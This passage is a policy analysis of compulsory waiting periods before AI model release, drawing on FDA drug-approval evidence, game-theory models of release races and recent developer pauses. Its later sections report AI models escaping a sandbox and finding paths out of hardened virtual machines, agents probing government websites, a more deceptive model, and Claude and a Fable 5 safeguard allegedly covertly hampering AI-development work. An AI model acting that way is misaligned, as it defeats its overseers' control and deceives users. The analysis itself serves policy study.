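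FDA staff disputed this study too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said it contained clear errors and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected for both, the link was no longer statistically significant. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), a larger FDA team, followed 219 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. Of these, 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 gained boxed warnings. The team found that neither outcome depended on how close to the agency's deadline a drug was approved.

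The FDA has an interest in this answer, and a study with only 11 withdrawals could easily miss a real effect. In a separate analysis published in JAMA in 2017, outside researchers Nicholas Downing and colleagues again found that drugs approved near their review deadlines had significantly more safety problems after approval. The link probably exists, but its size is still uncertain.

### Difficult drugs take longer to review

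Even if drugs approved just before a review deadline do have more safety problems later, that wouldn't prove that rushing causes the problems. A drug with worrying trial results raises more questions, so its review is more likely to run up to the deadline. It is also more likely to cause safety problems later, however carefully the reviewers work.

Two other results fit this explanation. Downing's team found fewer later problems among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, found that after a review of more than 400 days, the first safety action came in about a sixth of the usual time. These results are more likely to arise because reviewers spend longest on the drugs that worry them than because long reviews make drugs more dangerous.

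Similar figures for AI will have the same problem. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra extra attention because it looked risky. If models with long reviews have more faults after release, that will not show that the reviews were useless.

Comparing drugs by the date they were approved is a cleaner test, because the calendar has little to do with how dangerous a drug is. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December and at the ends of months. In the United States, 15% of approvals came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The difference was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December.

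Cohen and colleagues checked whether drugs approved in December were more novel or treated different diseases, and whether companies timed their applications to get a hasty review. None of these explained the pattern, and they conclude that regulators rush to finish pending reviews. They roughly estimate that this rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe, but the estimate assumes that the drug caused every extra reported death, which such reports can't establish.

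One of their remedies resembles a waiting period but includes a second review, which a plain waiting period does not guarantee. Drugs approved during a busy spell would go into a "holding-tank" and be evaluated once more, perhaps in early January, before going on sale. The delay would be short and would apply only to approvals that were probably rushed. An AI regulator could do something similar when several developers submit models at once, or when a developer brings a launch forward to match a rival's.

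### Problems that take years to appear

Downing's team followed all 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an official safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, according to The Hospitalist's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so most of these drugs stayed on sale and doctors learned to use them more carefully.

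Doernberg and colleagues extended the period to 2019 and found a lower rate, 23% of 560 drugs. The lower rate may not be an improvement, since the newest drugs had been on sale for only about five years when the study ended. Rates differ in other studies, partly because researchers counted different things.

| Drugs | What counted | Share of drugs | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 approved in the US, 2001 to 2010 | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32% | Median of 4.2 years to the first |
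| 560 approved in the US, 2001 to 2019 | The same | 23% | Over a median follow-up of 12.1 years |
| 548 in an earlier US study | Withdrawal or boxed warning | 20%, estimated over 25 years | Half of the changes within seven years |
| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated US approval, 2011 to 2020 | The same as the first row, plus milder new warnings | 69% | Median of 2.2 years to the first |
| Drugs approved in Canada, 1990 to 2009 | Withdrawal only | 4.2% | Rate steady across the period |

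The third row combines figures from *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* and *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. The last two rows come from *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* and *How safe are new drugs?*. In the earlier US study, half of the withdrawals came within two years, so the worst faults surfaced sooner than the rest, but two years is still about eight times as long as a 90-day wait.

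Some safety problems are discovered only after approval because most of the trials on which the FDA bases its approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and tripling the trial's size raises that chance only to 26%. A six-month trial of any size will miss a side effect that takes two years to develop.

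Giving reviewers more time with the same application would not help them foresee later safety problems either, because they are reading data that companies have already collected. Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that the later problems were "not discernible during a pre-marketing review". They also found no link between the size of a drug's trials and its later problems. That is harder to explain, but regulators may demand larger trials for drugs that already look risky, or all the trials may have been too small for the differences to matter.

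A 90-day hold on approved drugs would therefore have revealed very few safety problems, because nobody would have been taking them. The number of users also matters after approval. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to reach their first safety action. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, the researchers attributed this to the difficulty of detecting problems among so few patients. Problems are similarly hard to detect in an AI model that only 20 companies can use.

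Better monitoring may shorten the delay in finding safety problems. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs after approval and to order new studies. Among drugs that had a safety action within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. Across all drugs, there was no significant difference in timing, and the study could not show that the law caused the earlier actions. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), Downing said that linking medical records, insurance claims and patient registries might reveal problems sooner. AI developers already have equivalent records for the models they host, because they can read the logs.

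### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The 4.2-year figure should not be applied to AI, where problems can surface much sooner. A popular model can have more conversations in a day than a new drug has patients in a decade, and users exposed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update within three days. Models also rarely stay current for four years; GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, followed GPT-6 Astra after 75 days.

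A single review before sale makes more sense for drugs than for AI models. A pill's chemistry stays the same after approval, even if doctors learn to prescribe it differently, but developers keep changing models, their instructions and their safeguards after release. Grok's antisemitic posts followed a change of this kind.

Drugs also differ from AI models in that few people deliberately try to make them harm others. Some people crush or hoard addictive painkillers, but a side effect usually affects a roughly stable share of patients, whereas a published jailbreak lets anyone cause harm on purpose. This difference favors a short wait for AI, because skilled testers can search for jailbreaks and often find them within hours, while detecting a side effect that affects one in 10,000 patients requires observing many patients.

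Drug approval is the best precedent for a release standard, but drug trials test defined outcomes, such as whether a medicine lowers blood pressure in adults with a particular condition. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, so we learn less from its passing a set of tests. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials are never approved, and the FDA approves about 60% of the applications it receives. If the law had required companies only to wait, they could have sold the drugs in the other 40% a few months later. Much of the protection comes from the agency's power to refuse, which depends on experts agreeing on what counts as a good result, and for AI they mostly don't agree yet.

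A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than a drug, because the developer can replace it within about a day. A drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients, and each country makes its own decision. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) had to search regulators' websites, a World Health Organization list and textbooks to trace when countries had withdrawn drugs linked to deaths (*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed*). Open-weight models are harder to withdraw than drugs, because people can copy them and they never run out.

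### The patients who wait

Slow reviews also harm people, but those people are hard to identify. Patients who die of a drug's side effects may appear in a safety report, but no report about the drug includes patients who died before it became available. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2007) estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost, assuming the 1992 law was to blame for every drug later withdrawn.

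That ceiling is uncertain because estimates of the deaths from one withdrawn painkiller, Vioxx, range from about 1,300 to more than 60,000. Some patients' advocates also came to regret faster approval. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who had campaigned for faster access and later said, "We have arrived in hell", because toxic drugs were reaching patients without good evidence that they worked.

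The FDA sped up drug reviews partly by adding staff. Its drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, largely funded by fees from drug companies. Legislators could similarly charge AI developers fees to fund more evaluators, who could do more testing in the same number of days.

Drug approval also shows how deadly a hidden fault must be to justify a delay. Suppose a new drug would save 12,000 lives a year, so a 30-day delay would lead to about 1,000 deaths. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the drug has a hidden fault, and a 20% chance that the extra 30 days would expose the fault if it exists. The delay then saves lives on balance only if the fault would have killed more than 50,000 people before anyone noticed it. If better testing raised the chance of exposing the fault to 80%, the threshold would fall to 12,500.

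Most AI users lose less by waiting than a patient with no other treatment does, because they still have the previous model. During a 30-day wait, they go without only the new model's improvements over the previous one.

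## Game theory: does a compulsory wait make developers rush?

A developer facing a compulsory wait might declare its model finished earlier so that the wait starts earlier, especially if it expects a rival to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, is the usual tool for working out how developers would act on such expectations.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) uses game theory to argue that any compulsory wait, however short, gives the public a worse and more dangerous product than having no rule. His proof contains a mistake, but the corrected game shows which waiting periods developers could evade.

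### Why each developer releases too early

Two developers start work at the same moment, and each chooses when to release. A product's quality after time t is

q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt),

so it rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1. Its value to customers equals its quality. The harm it does to society is (1 − q)², which is large for a crude product and zero for a perfect one. The first developer to release gets a share α of the market and the other gets 1 − α, or they split it evenly if they tie. Both discount the future at a rate r, so a developer that releases at time t earns

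e^(−rt) × q(t) × market share.

Qi sets α = 0.7, γ = 1 and r = 0.1. A developer without a rival would keep working until better quality no longer made up for the delay, at time ln((γ + r)/r)/γ, or 2.40. The product would then have a quality of 0.91 and a discounted value of 0.715.

When there are two developers, the one that releases second no longer has a rival to beat, so it also waits until time 2.40 and earns 30% of 0.715, or about 0.215. The one that releases first earns 0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)), which reaches 0.215 at time 0.38. Each developer would rather go second before that time and first after it. If both planned to release at time 1, either could raise its share from 50% to 70% by releasing slightly earlier. This undercutting continues back to time 0.38, when quality is only 0.316.

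The best release date for society is much later. Qi counts half of each product's value as a benefit, because the two share the market, and subtracts the harm multiplied by a weight λ, which he sets at 1. The discounted total is highest at time 2.64, when quality is 0.93. Releasing a product with a quality below 0.5 does more harm than good, so in this example the race puts a harmful product on the market.

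The release date depends heavily on the leader's share of the market. Under the same formula, developers release at 0.72 if the leader gets 60%, at 0.38 if it gets 70%, and at 0.08 if it gets 90%. If the leader gets 70% and a third developer joins, so that two followers share the remaining 30%, the date moves forward from 0.38 to 0.17. The 70% share is an illustration, not a measurement of the AI market.

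Qi has both developers releasing at time 0.38, which doesn't quite fit his own payoffs. Releasing together would earn each about 0.15, but either could earn 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. One early release and one late one is the more natural outcome. His figures for society's loss count two early releases, so they are probably too high.

### The claim that a wait lowers quality

Qi then adds a compulsory wait of length Δ. A developer declares its product complete, freezes it for review, and releases it when the wait ends. He compares this with drug approval, where a company cannot reformulate a drug during the FDA's review.

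He concludes that developers would respond to a wait of Δ by declaring completion exactly Δ earlier. With a wait of 0.19, they would declare at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, but the frozen product would have a quality of 0.173 instead of 0.316. With a wait of 0.38 or longer, they would declare completion on the first day and release something they had barely begun.

This objection would be serious if it were right, because a law meant to give testers more time would take that time from development, and the public would get a cruder model on the same day as before.

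### Checking the proof

The check below is a new derivation from Qi's stated payoffs, not a published result.

Suppose a developer declares at time a, with the product frozen from then on. If it leads, it earns

α × e^(−r(a + Δ)) × q(a).

If it follows, it picks its own best declaration date b and earns

(1 − α) × e^(−r(b + Δ)) × q(b).

The expressions for the leader's and the follower's profits both contain the factor e^(−rΔ), because the wait delays both profits equally. The factor cancels when a developer compares the two to decide whether to lead, leaving the same condition as in the game without a wait. Developers therefore still declare at 0.38. They release at 0.57, with quality unchanged at 0.316.

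In the appendix, Qi does the same division and notes that it gives the original condition. Qi then says the declaration comes at 0.38 minus Δ, but that does not follow from the condition.

With a frozen wait of 0.19, a developer would earn about 0.117 if it declared at 0.19 and led the market, but 0.211 if it let its rival lead. A profit-maximizing developer would therefore not declare that early.

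Early declarations do make sense if developers can keep improving the product during the wait. Profit then depends only on the release date, and developers still want to release at 0.38, so under a wait of 0.19 they declare at 0.19. The release date and quality don't change. Qi disagrees here too, saying that without a freeze the wait would delay release by Δ and raise quality. He seems to have combined the declaration date from one case with the quality from the other.

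The table compares the results for a wait of 0.19. Welfare is Qi's measure of society's net benefit, with both developers releasing together.

| Rule | Declaration | Release | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.316 | −0.59 |
| Frozen product, Qi's result | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.173 | −1.14 |
| Frozen product, corrected | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.316 | −0.58 |
| Improvement allowed, Qi's result | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.434 | −0.19 |
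| Improvement allowed, corrected | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.316 | −0.59 |

The frozen wait produces a tiny gain only because it delays a harmful product. If the product were beneficial, the same wait would cause a small loss.

The result also holds between the two extremes. If development continues at half speed during the wait, developers declare at 0.285 and release at 0.475, and quality is again 0.316. In this game, a short wait that applies equally to everyone can change when developers declare, when they release, or both, but it never changes the quality of the released model.

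A similar cancellation appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which examines a race to deploy artificial general intelligence. A catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, so its size cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, and even an enormous danger does not slow them down. Neither a shared wait nor a shared disaster makes going second more attractive.

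### What the corrected game says about a waiting period

A wait that starts when a developer says it has finished is easy to evade if work can continue afterward. Qi doesn't specify his unit of time, but a discount rate of 0.1 suggests a year, which would make 0.38 about 140 days. If so, developers could declare early and keep working through a 14-, 30- or 90-day wait. Heron's developer could do the same if it were allowed to start the wait with the rough checkpoint of March 1. Only a wait longer than 0.38 would constrain them, because nobody can declare a product finished before starting it.

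A frozen wait by itself only gives the public the same product later. It improves safety if testers learn something during the wait and someone then repairs the product or keeps it off the market. At a quality of 0.316, repairs would have to remove about two-thirds of the harm for society to break even on the release.

The payoffs also suggest which work to allow during the wait. Allowing improvements that customers would pay for encourages developers to declare a model finished earlier, which cancels out the gain. Allowing repairs that only reduce harm to other people doesn't, because that harm doesn't affect the developer's profit. A legislature could therefore freeze a model's abilities but allow safety repairs. This rule would be hard to enforce, since one round of training can affect both abilities and safety. A developer might also postpone safety work that it would otherwise have done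 before the declaration.

Qi predicts that models released under compulsory waits will be measurably worse than similar models released elsewhere. The corrected game predicts no difference in quality, so evidence could eventually decide between the two predictions. Qi suggests China's filing system as a real example of a frozen review, but leaves open how it affects quality.

### What the game leaves out

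Harm in Qi's game is a known function of quality, so testers have nothing to discover, yet discovering unknown harms is the main reason for a waiting period. The game also assumes that a better model is a safer one, which isn't true of recent models. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be much better than its predecessor at working alone, but it was also more deceptive. A model that gets better at breaking into networks becomes more useful to defenders, but also more dangerous if attackers use it.

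In an extension, Qi lets quality vary at random and argues that this makes a frozen wait worse, because a developer has to commit before knowing how further work would turn out. He has a point about flexibility, but he assumes that a developer cannot withdraw after declaring. A law could easily let the developer withdraw the model, improve it and start a new wait.

Both developers in the game face the same rule. If only one had to wait, the factor e^(−rΔ) would no longer cancel. If that developer declared at 0.38, its exempt rival would know that the developer could not release before 0.57. The rival could keep improving its own product, release it just before then, and take the 70% share with a quality of 0.43, compared with 0.316 for the first release in the ordinary race. The public might be no worse off, but the developer under the rule would lose its lead and have good reason to lobby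 against the law or move abroad.

### Release standards and required tests

Qi's case for release standards does not depend on the faulty proof. If the law bars products with a quality below 0.93, neither developer can gain by releasing early, and both release at time 2.64, the best date for society. Any standard between 0.316 and 0.93 helps, while a higher one delays good products for too long. A tax equal to the harm works less well because it delays release only until time 0.78. Binding promises by the developers to wait until time 2.40 would achieve nearly as much as the ideal standard.

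The standard does so well partly because the regulator in the model can measure quality perfectly and knows exactly how harmful each quality level is. Qi acknowledges part of the difficulty, noting that Europe has struggled to write its technical standards and that a vague standard may simply act as a delay. Developers could also release first in countries without a standard.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study what a regulator should do when nobody knows in advance how much harm an AI system will do. They consider a single developer that is more optimistic about the danger than society is. Making the developer pay for damage doesn't work, because it expects to pay little. When uncertainty is high, the best policy is to require a test on a limited number of users and then let the regulator approve or refuse a wider release based on the results.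 If uncertainty is low, the developer may release immediately.

This analysis is the clearest formal support for a delay before full release, but it would not support a uniform one. The delay is worthwhile because people use the product during it and a regulator can act on what they find. The right number of users depends on the stakes. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, a regulator who sees half the developer's ratio of benefit to cost should allow a test only a quarter as large as the developer would choose. The analysis includes no rivals, so it cannot show whether competitors would rush to start their tests.

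*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy immediately or spend a period testing privately. Suppose a product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, a safe product earns 1, an unsafe one costs its maker 1, and testing always detects the danger. Deploying without a test then loses 0.10 on average, so the firms would jointly do best by waiting.

Each firm may deploy anyway to keep a larger share of the later market. This advantage equals the probability that both products are safe multiplied by the amount by which the leader's share exceeds one half. Both firms rush when the advantage is above 0.10 and wait when it is below 0.05. Between those values, each firm deploys only if it expects the other to, which the economists call fear of missing out.

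If the leader keeps 70% of the market and the two products' risks are unrelated, the advantage is worth 0.04 and both firms wait. If the leader's share is the same but the products are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe, the advantage is worth 0.09, and fear alone can start a race. If the products are that alike and the leader keeps 90% of the market, the advantage is worth 0.18 and a race is certain. Frontier models have much in common, so the cases with similar products may be more realistic.

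A compulsory wait with good testing would stop both kinds of race, and both firms would earn more than if they had rushed. This is nearly the opposite of Qi's conclusion. But Choi and colleagues also find cases where firms wait too long. When private tests are poor and the products are alike, each firm hopes the other will deploy first and reveal whether the technology is safe. A compulsory wait would then block a useful experiment, unless the possible harm to society was so large that neither firm should test the technology on the public.

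### Stages in theory

Qi also sketches a staged release, in which a developer first deploys to a fraction of the market. Sales and harm are both proportional to that fraction, and the developer learns something about safety before deciding whether to expand. He finds that starting small is best, especially when the harm is very uncertain. But competition shortens the stages, because a developer that holds back loses part of its first-mover advantage. A legal minimum length for each stage could counter that pressure if it also applied to rivals. The assumption that harm shrinks with the number of users fits accidental faults better than deliberate attacks.

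Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, address such attacks directly. In their game, a laboratory decides when defenders and attackers get a new model, and the two sides then race over flaws in software. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The time each side needs depends on its chance of completing a step in a given week. Their estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, imply these average times for a single flaw:

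| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

The defender gets ahead only when it has sole access to the better model. A plain 90-day wait keeps both sides in the last row for three months and then moves them to the first row, so the defender is behind throughout. The researchers also assume that it takes nine weeks after a patch ships for every user to install it.

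Landolt and colleagues calculate that if attackers and defenders are competing over two flaws, the laboratory should give defenders a 24-week head start, which lowers attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 a week. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks, close to the 90-day wait. Both numbers are uncertain, because the weekly chances came from a panel of simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the penalty for delay from a range where the decision was not obvious. Some head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of their simulations for each new model.

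Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers how such a head start should affect legal liability. A longer period of protected access justifies holding people liable for more of the harm, because they have had time to prepare before attackers get the model. When delay is expensive, a shorter period with partial liability can be better. Depending on the costs, the best choice may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately, so this analysis doesn't support one fixed number of days either.

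### Races that a release date cannot stop

Two other papers study developers that slow AI development instead of release. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger comes from developing the technology, so a rule that delayed only public release would not reduce it. Each firm may be willing to stop if its rival does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a bounded level of technology. Both may continue until disaster if they find out slowly or seriously doubt that the other would ever stop.

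Rivals can verify a wait before release more easily than a wait before internal use, because a public launch is hard to hide. They cannot easily see what another company's staff are running, so inspectors would have to provide that information.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a more flexible pause. The leading firm advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until either safety research or the rival firm catches up. This arrangement is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, the danger is greater and the firms are more patient. But even when safety research progresses very fast, each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

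## Delays that have happened, and what competitors did

Developers have delayed, withheld or paused frontier models often enough to give some idea of how much a compulsory wait would hurt them. So far, the harm looks smaller than talk of a race would suggest. But none of these delays is a clean test, because the company usually chose the delay or could keep selling the model elsewhere.

### Models that reached Europe late or never

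Europe provides the largest set of examples. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or never, and 7% reached the UK later or never. GovAI counts 68 cases in total, apparently treating the EU and the UK separately, since the percentages work out to about 41 and 26 releases.

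The researchers tentatively blame regulation for 56 of the 68 cases. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially its rules on training with personal data, and models that handle images, audio or live video were affected more than text models. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Meta delayed or withheld the most, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

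GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any of this. But it is too early to rule out the Act as a cause, because its provisions on general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the data ended.

GovAI highlights the length of only one delay, that of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic launched the model's web app in the US on March 4, 2024, and in the EU 71 days later, on May 14, though European developers could build on the model from the first day. Claude 3 Opus ranked as the most capable model in the world during the delay, but OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before the app reached the EU. In this case, a delay of between 30 and 90 days was long enough for a competitor to release its next model.

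The delay probably cost Anthropic little, because the company was selling the app in America and developer access in Europe throughout. A compulsory wait in its home market would have left it with only its previous model to sell.

The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If GovAI is right, companies were often waiting to find out what the law required of them, whereas with a fixed 30-day wait they would at least know when the wait would end.

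Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found no publicly released model that reached Europe late in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may have been the bigger barrier by then, since the export controls on Fable and Mythos cut off Europeans too. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the report, wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The dataset counts late models but doesn't measure what people lost by going without them, so it doesn't help policymakers decide how much weight to give delayed access.

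### China's filing process

China comes closer than Europe or America to a compulsory review before release. Under its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could sway public opinion. A 2024 technical standard sets out much of the assessment, including a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Many of these questions concern political content, so passing is weak evidence that the model would refuse to help with a cyberattack.

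This is a release standard, and the Measures set no minimum number of days, but the process can be slow. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model failed the first time, for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months.

In an early case, Baidu presented Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, and opened it to the general public 168 days later, on August 31, about two weeks after the Measures took effect. Baidu upgraded the underlying model in June, while only invited users had access. That fits the version of the waiting game in which developers keep improving a product during the wait, and it counts a little against Qi's suggestion that China's system is a frozen review. But the government was still writing the rules for most of those months, so the case is a poor guide to how long a developer would wait today.

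The filing process has not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. It covers services for the public in mainland China, so a company can apparently publish a model's weights for foreign users while its domestic app awaits approval. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, wrote in June that Chinese laboratories could produce open models close to the frontier at a fraction of American computing costs, and that those models had weaker safety guardrails.

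### Two American developers slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently slowed themselves down, though mostly in training.

OpenAI was the first to pause. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models. In late September, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

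Four weeks later, on October 23, OpenAI described the conditions for resuming in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had built an offline environment for training and testing and set its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. The pause produced specific repairs, so OpenAI could end it when they were ready rather than after a set number of days.

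Anthropic announced its own steps on November 30, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which had delayed some launches. This is also a release standard, and Anthropic both sets it and judges whether it has been met.

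Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. More than 100 employees are moving from core capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, following dozens of others in recent months. Anthropic has a separate 14-day wait before it uses new models for research on their successors.

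Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead. METR also estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now gives up roughly as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

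One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, and a third pointed to the staff transfers, which are a sacrifice whatever the training schedule was. All of these are guesses, because outsiders don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started training.

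The commercial evidence is mixed. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. Customers may be more nervous. According to the headline of Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, the two companies' earlier pledges to slow down had unsettled some of their startup customers.

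Skeptics suspect that Anthropic gains from its caution. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports complaints that Claude was quietly hampering harmless work on AI development, which could hold back competing startups. It was unclear whether Anthropic's documented safeguards were involved, but in June the company had apologized for a safeguard in Fable 5 that covertly weakened answers about building new AI models.

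### How rivals responded

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement within hours with a proposal, not a matching delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not set the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

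OpenAI also wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged a competitive disadvantage, but neither seems to have put a number on it. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.2, on November 9, about six weeks after OpenAI stopped training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. That model may have been well into training before the pause, so its release doesn't prove that the pause did little competitive harm. But if the pause set OpenAI back, it didn't make the company miss a round of releases.

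Google DeepMind showed no sign of slowing. The day before Amodei's essay, it credited AI self-improvement for a large gain in Gemini's abilities. In September, President Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead of China and would not be "putting on brakes".

By early December it was too soon to know whether anyone would take advantage of Anthropic's delay. A model that starts pretraining in January instead of November won't reach customers until months later, and a rival's gain couldn't become visible before then.

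Two overlapping government restrictions in June came closer to a shared wait. The government kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, and for the last few of those days it also had OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. During the overlap, neither company could take advantage of the other's absence by launching its best model to the public. The overlap was partly luck, since the two restrictions had different legal bases and neither had a published end date.

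### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's written policy has moved in the opposite direction from its conduct. Since 2023 the company had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in advance. In February 2026 it removed that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its main reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told TIME that stopping would help nobody while competitors were racing ahead.

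Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model without any commitment from a competitor. This showed that the February reasoning, which was mainly about open-ended delays, was too pessimistic about short ones. The timing may also have helped, because OpenAI had stopped training twice since July and Anthropic was giving up less than it would have in the spring. Developers in the economists' models behave this way when each is willing to wait only if it expects the other to, but the two companies may have been reacting to the same alarming incidents.

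Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

The argument for such a clause is that OpenAI's safeguards don't protect anyone from a danger that is already freely available elsewhere. GovAI has raised concerns about policies that let a company lower its safeguards because of what a competitor has released. One concern is presumably that the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. If a second company had a similar clause, a single reckless release could lead both companies to loosen their rules, and each could then cite the other's looser rules.

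A legal waiting period would include this clause only if legislators added it. Developers would press them to do so, asking why they must hold a model for 90 days when an equally dangerous one is already available to download.

Anthropic's strategy is to compete on safety so that others copy its practices, and Amodei (2026) concedes in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, emphasizes this concession because it weakens the case for racing to stay ahead. A developer that fell a few weeks behind because of a waiting period would lose some customers and influence, but by Amodei's account it would still influence other developers' safety practices to some extent.

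### A lawsuit over slowing down together

Developers could avoid the disadvantage of waiting alone by agreeing to wait together, but in the United States an agreement among competitors to hold back products may be illegal. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

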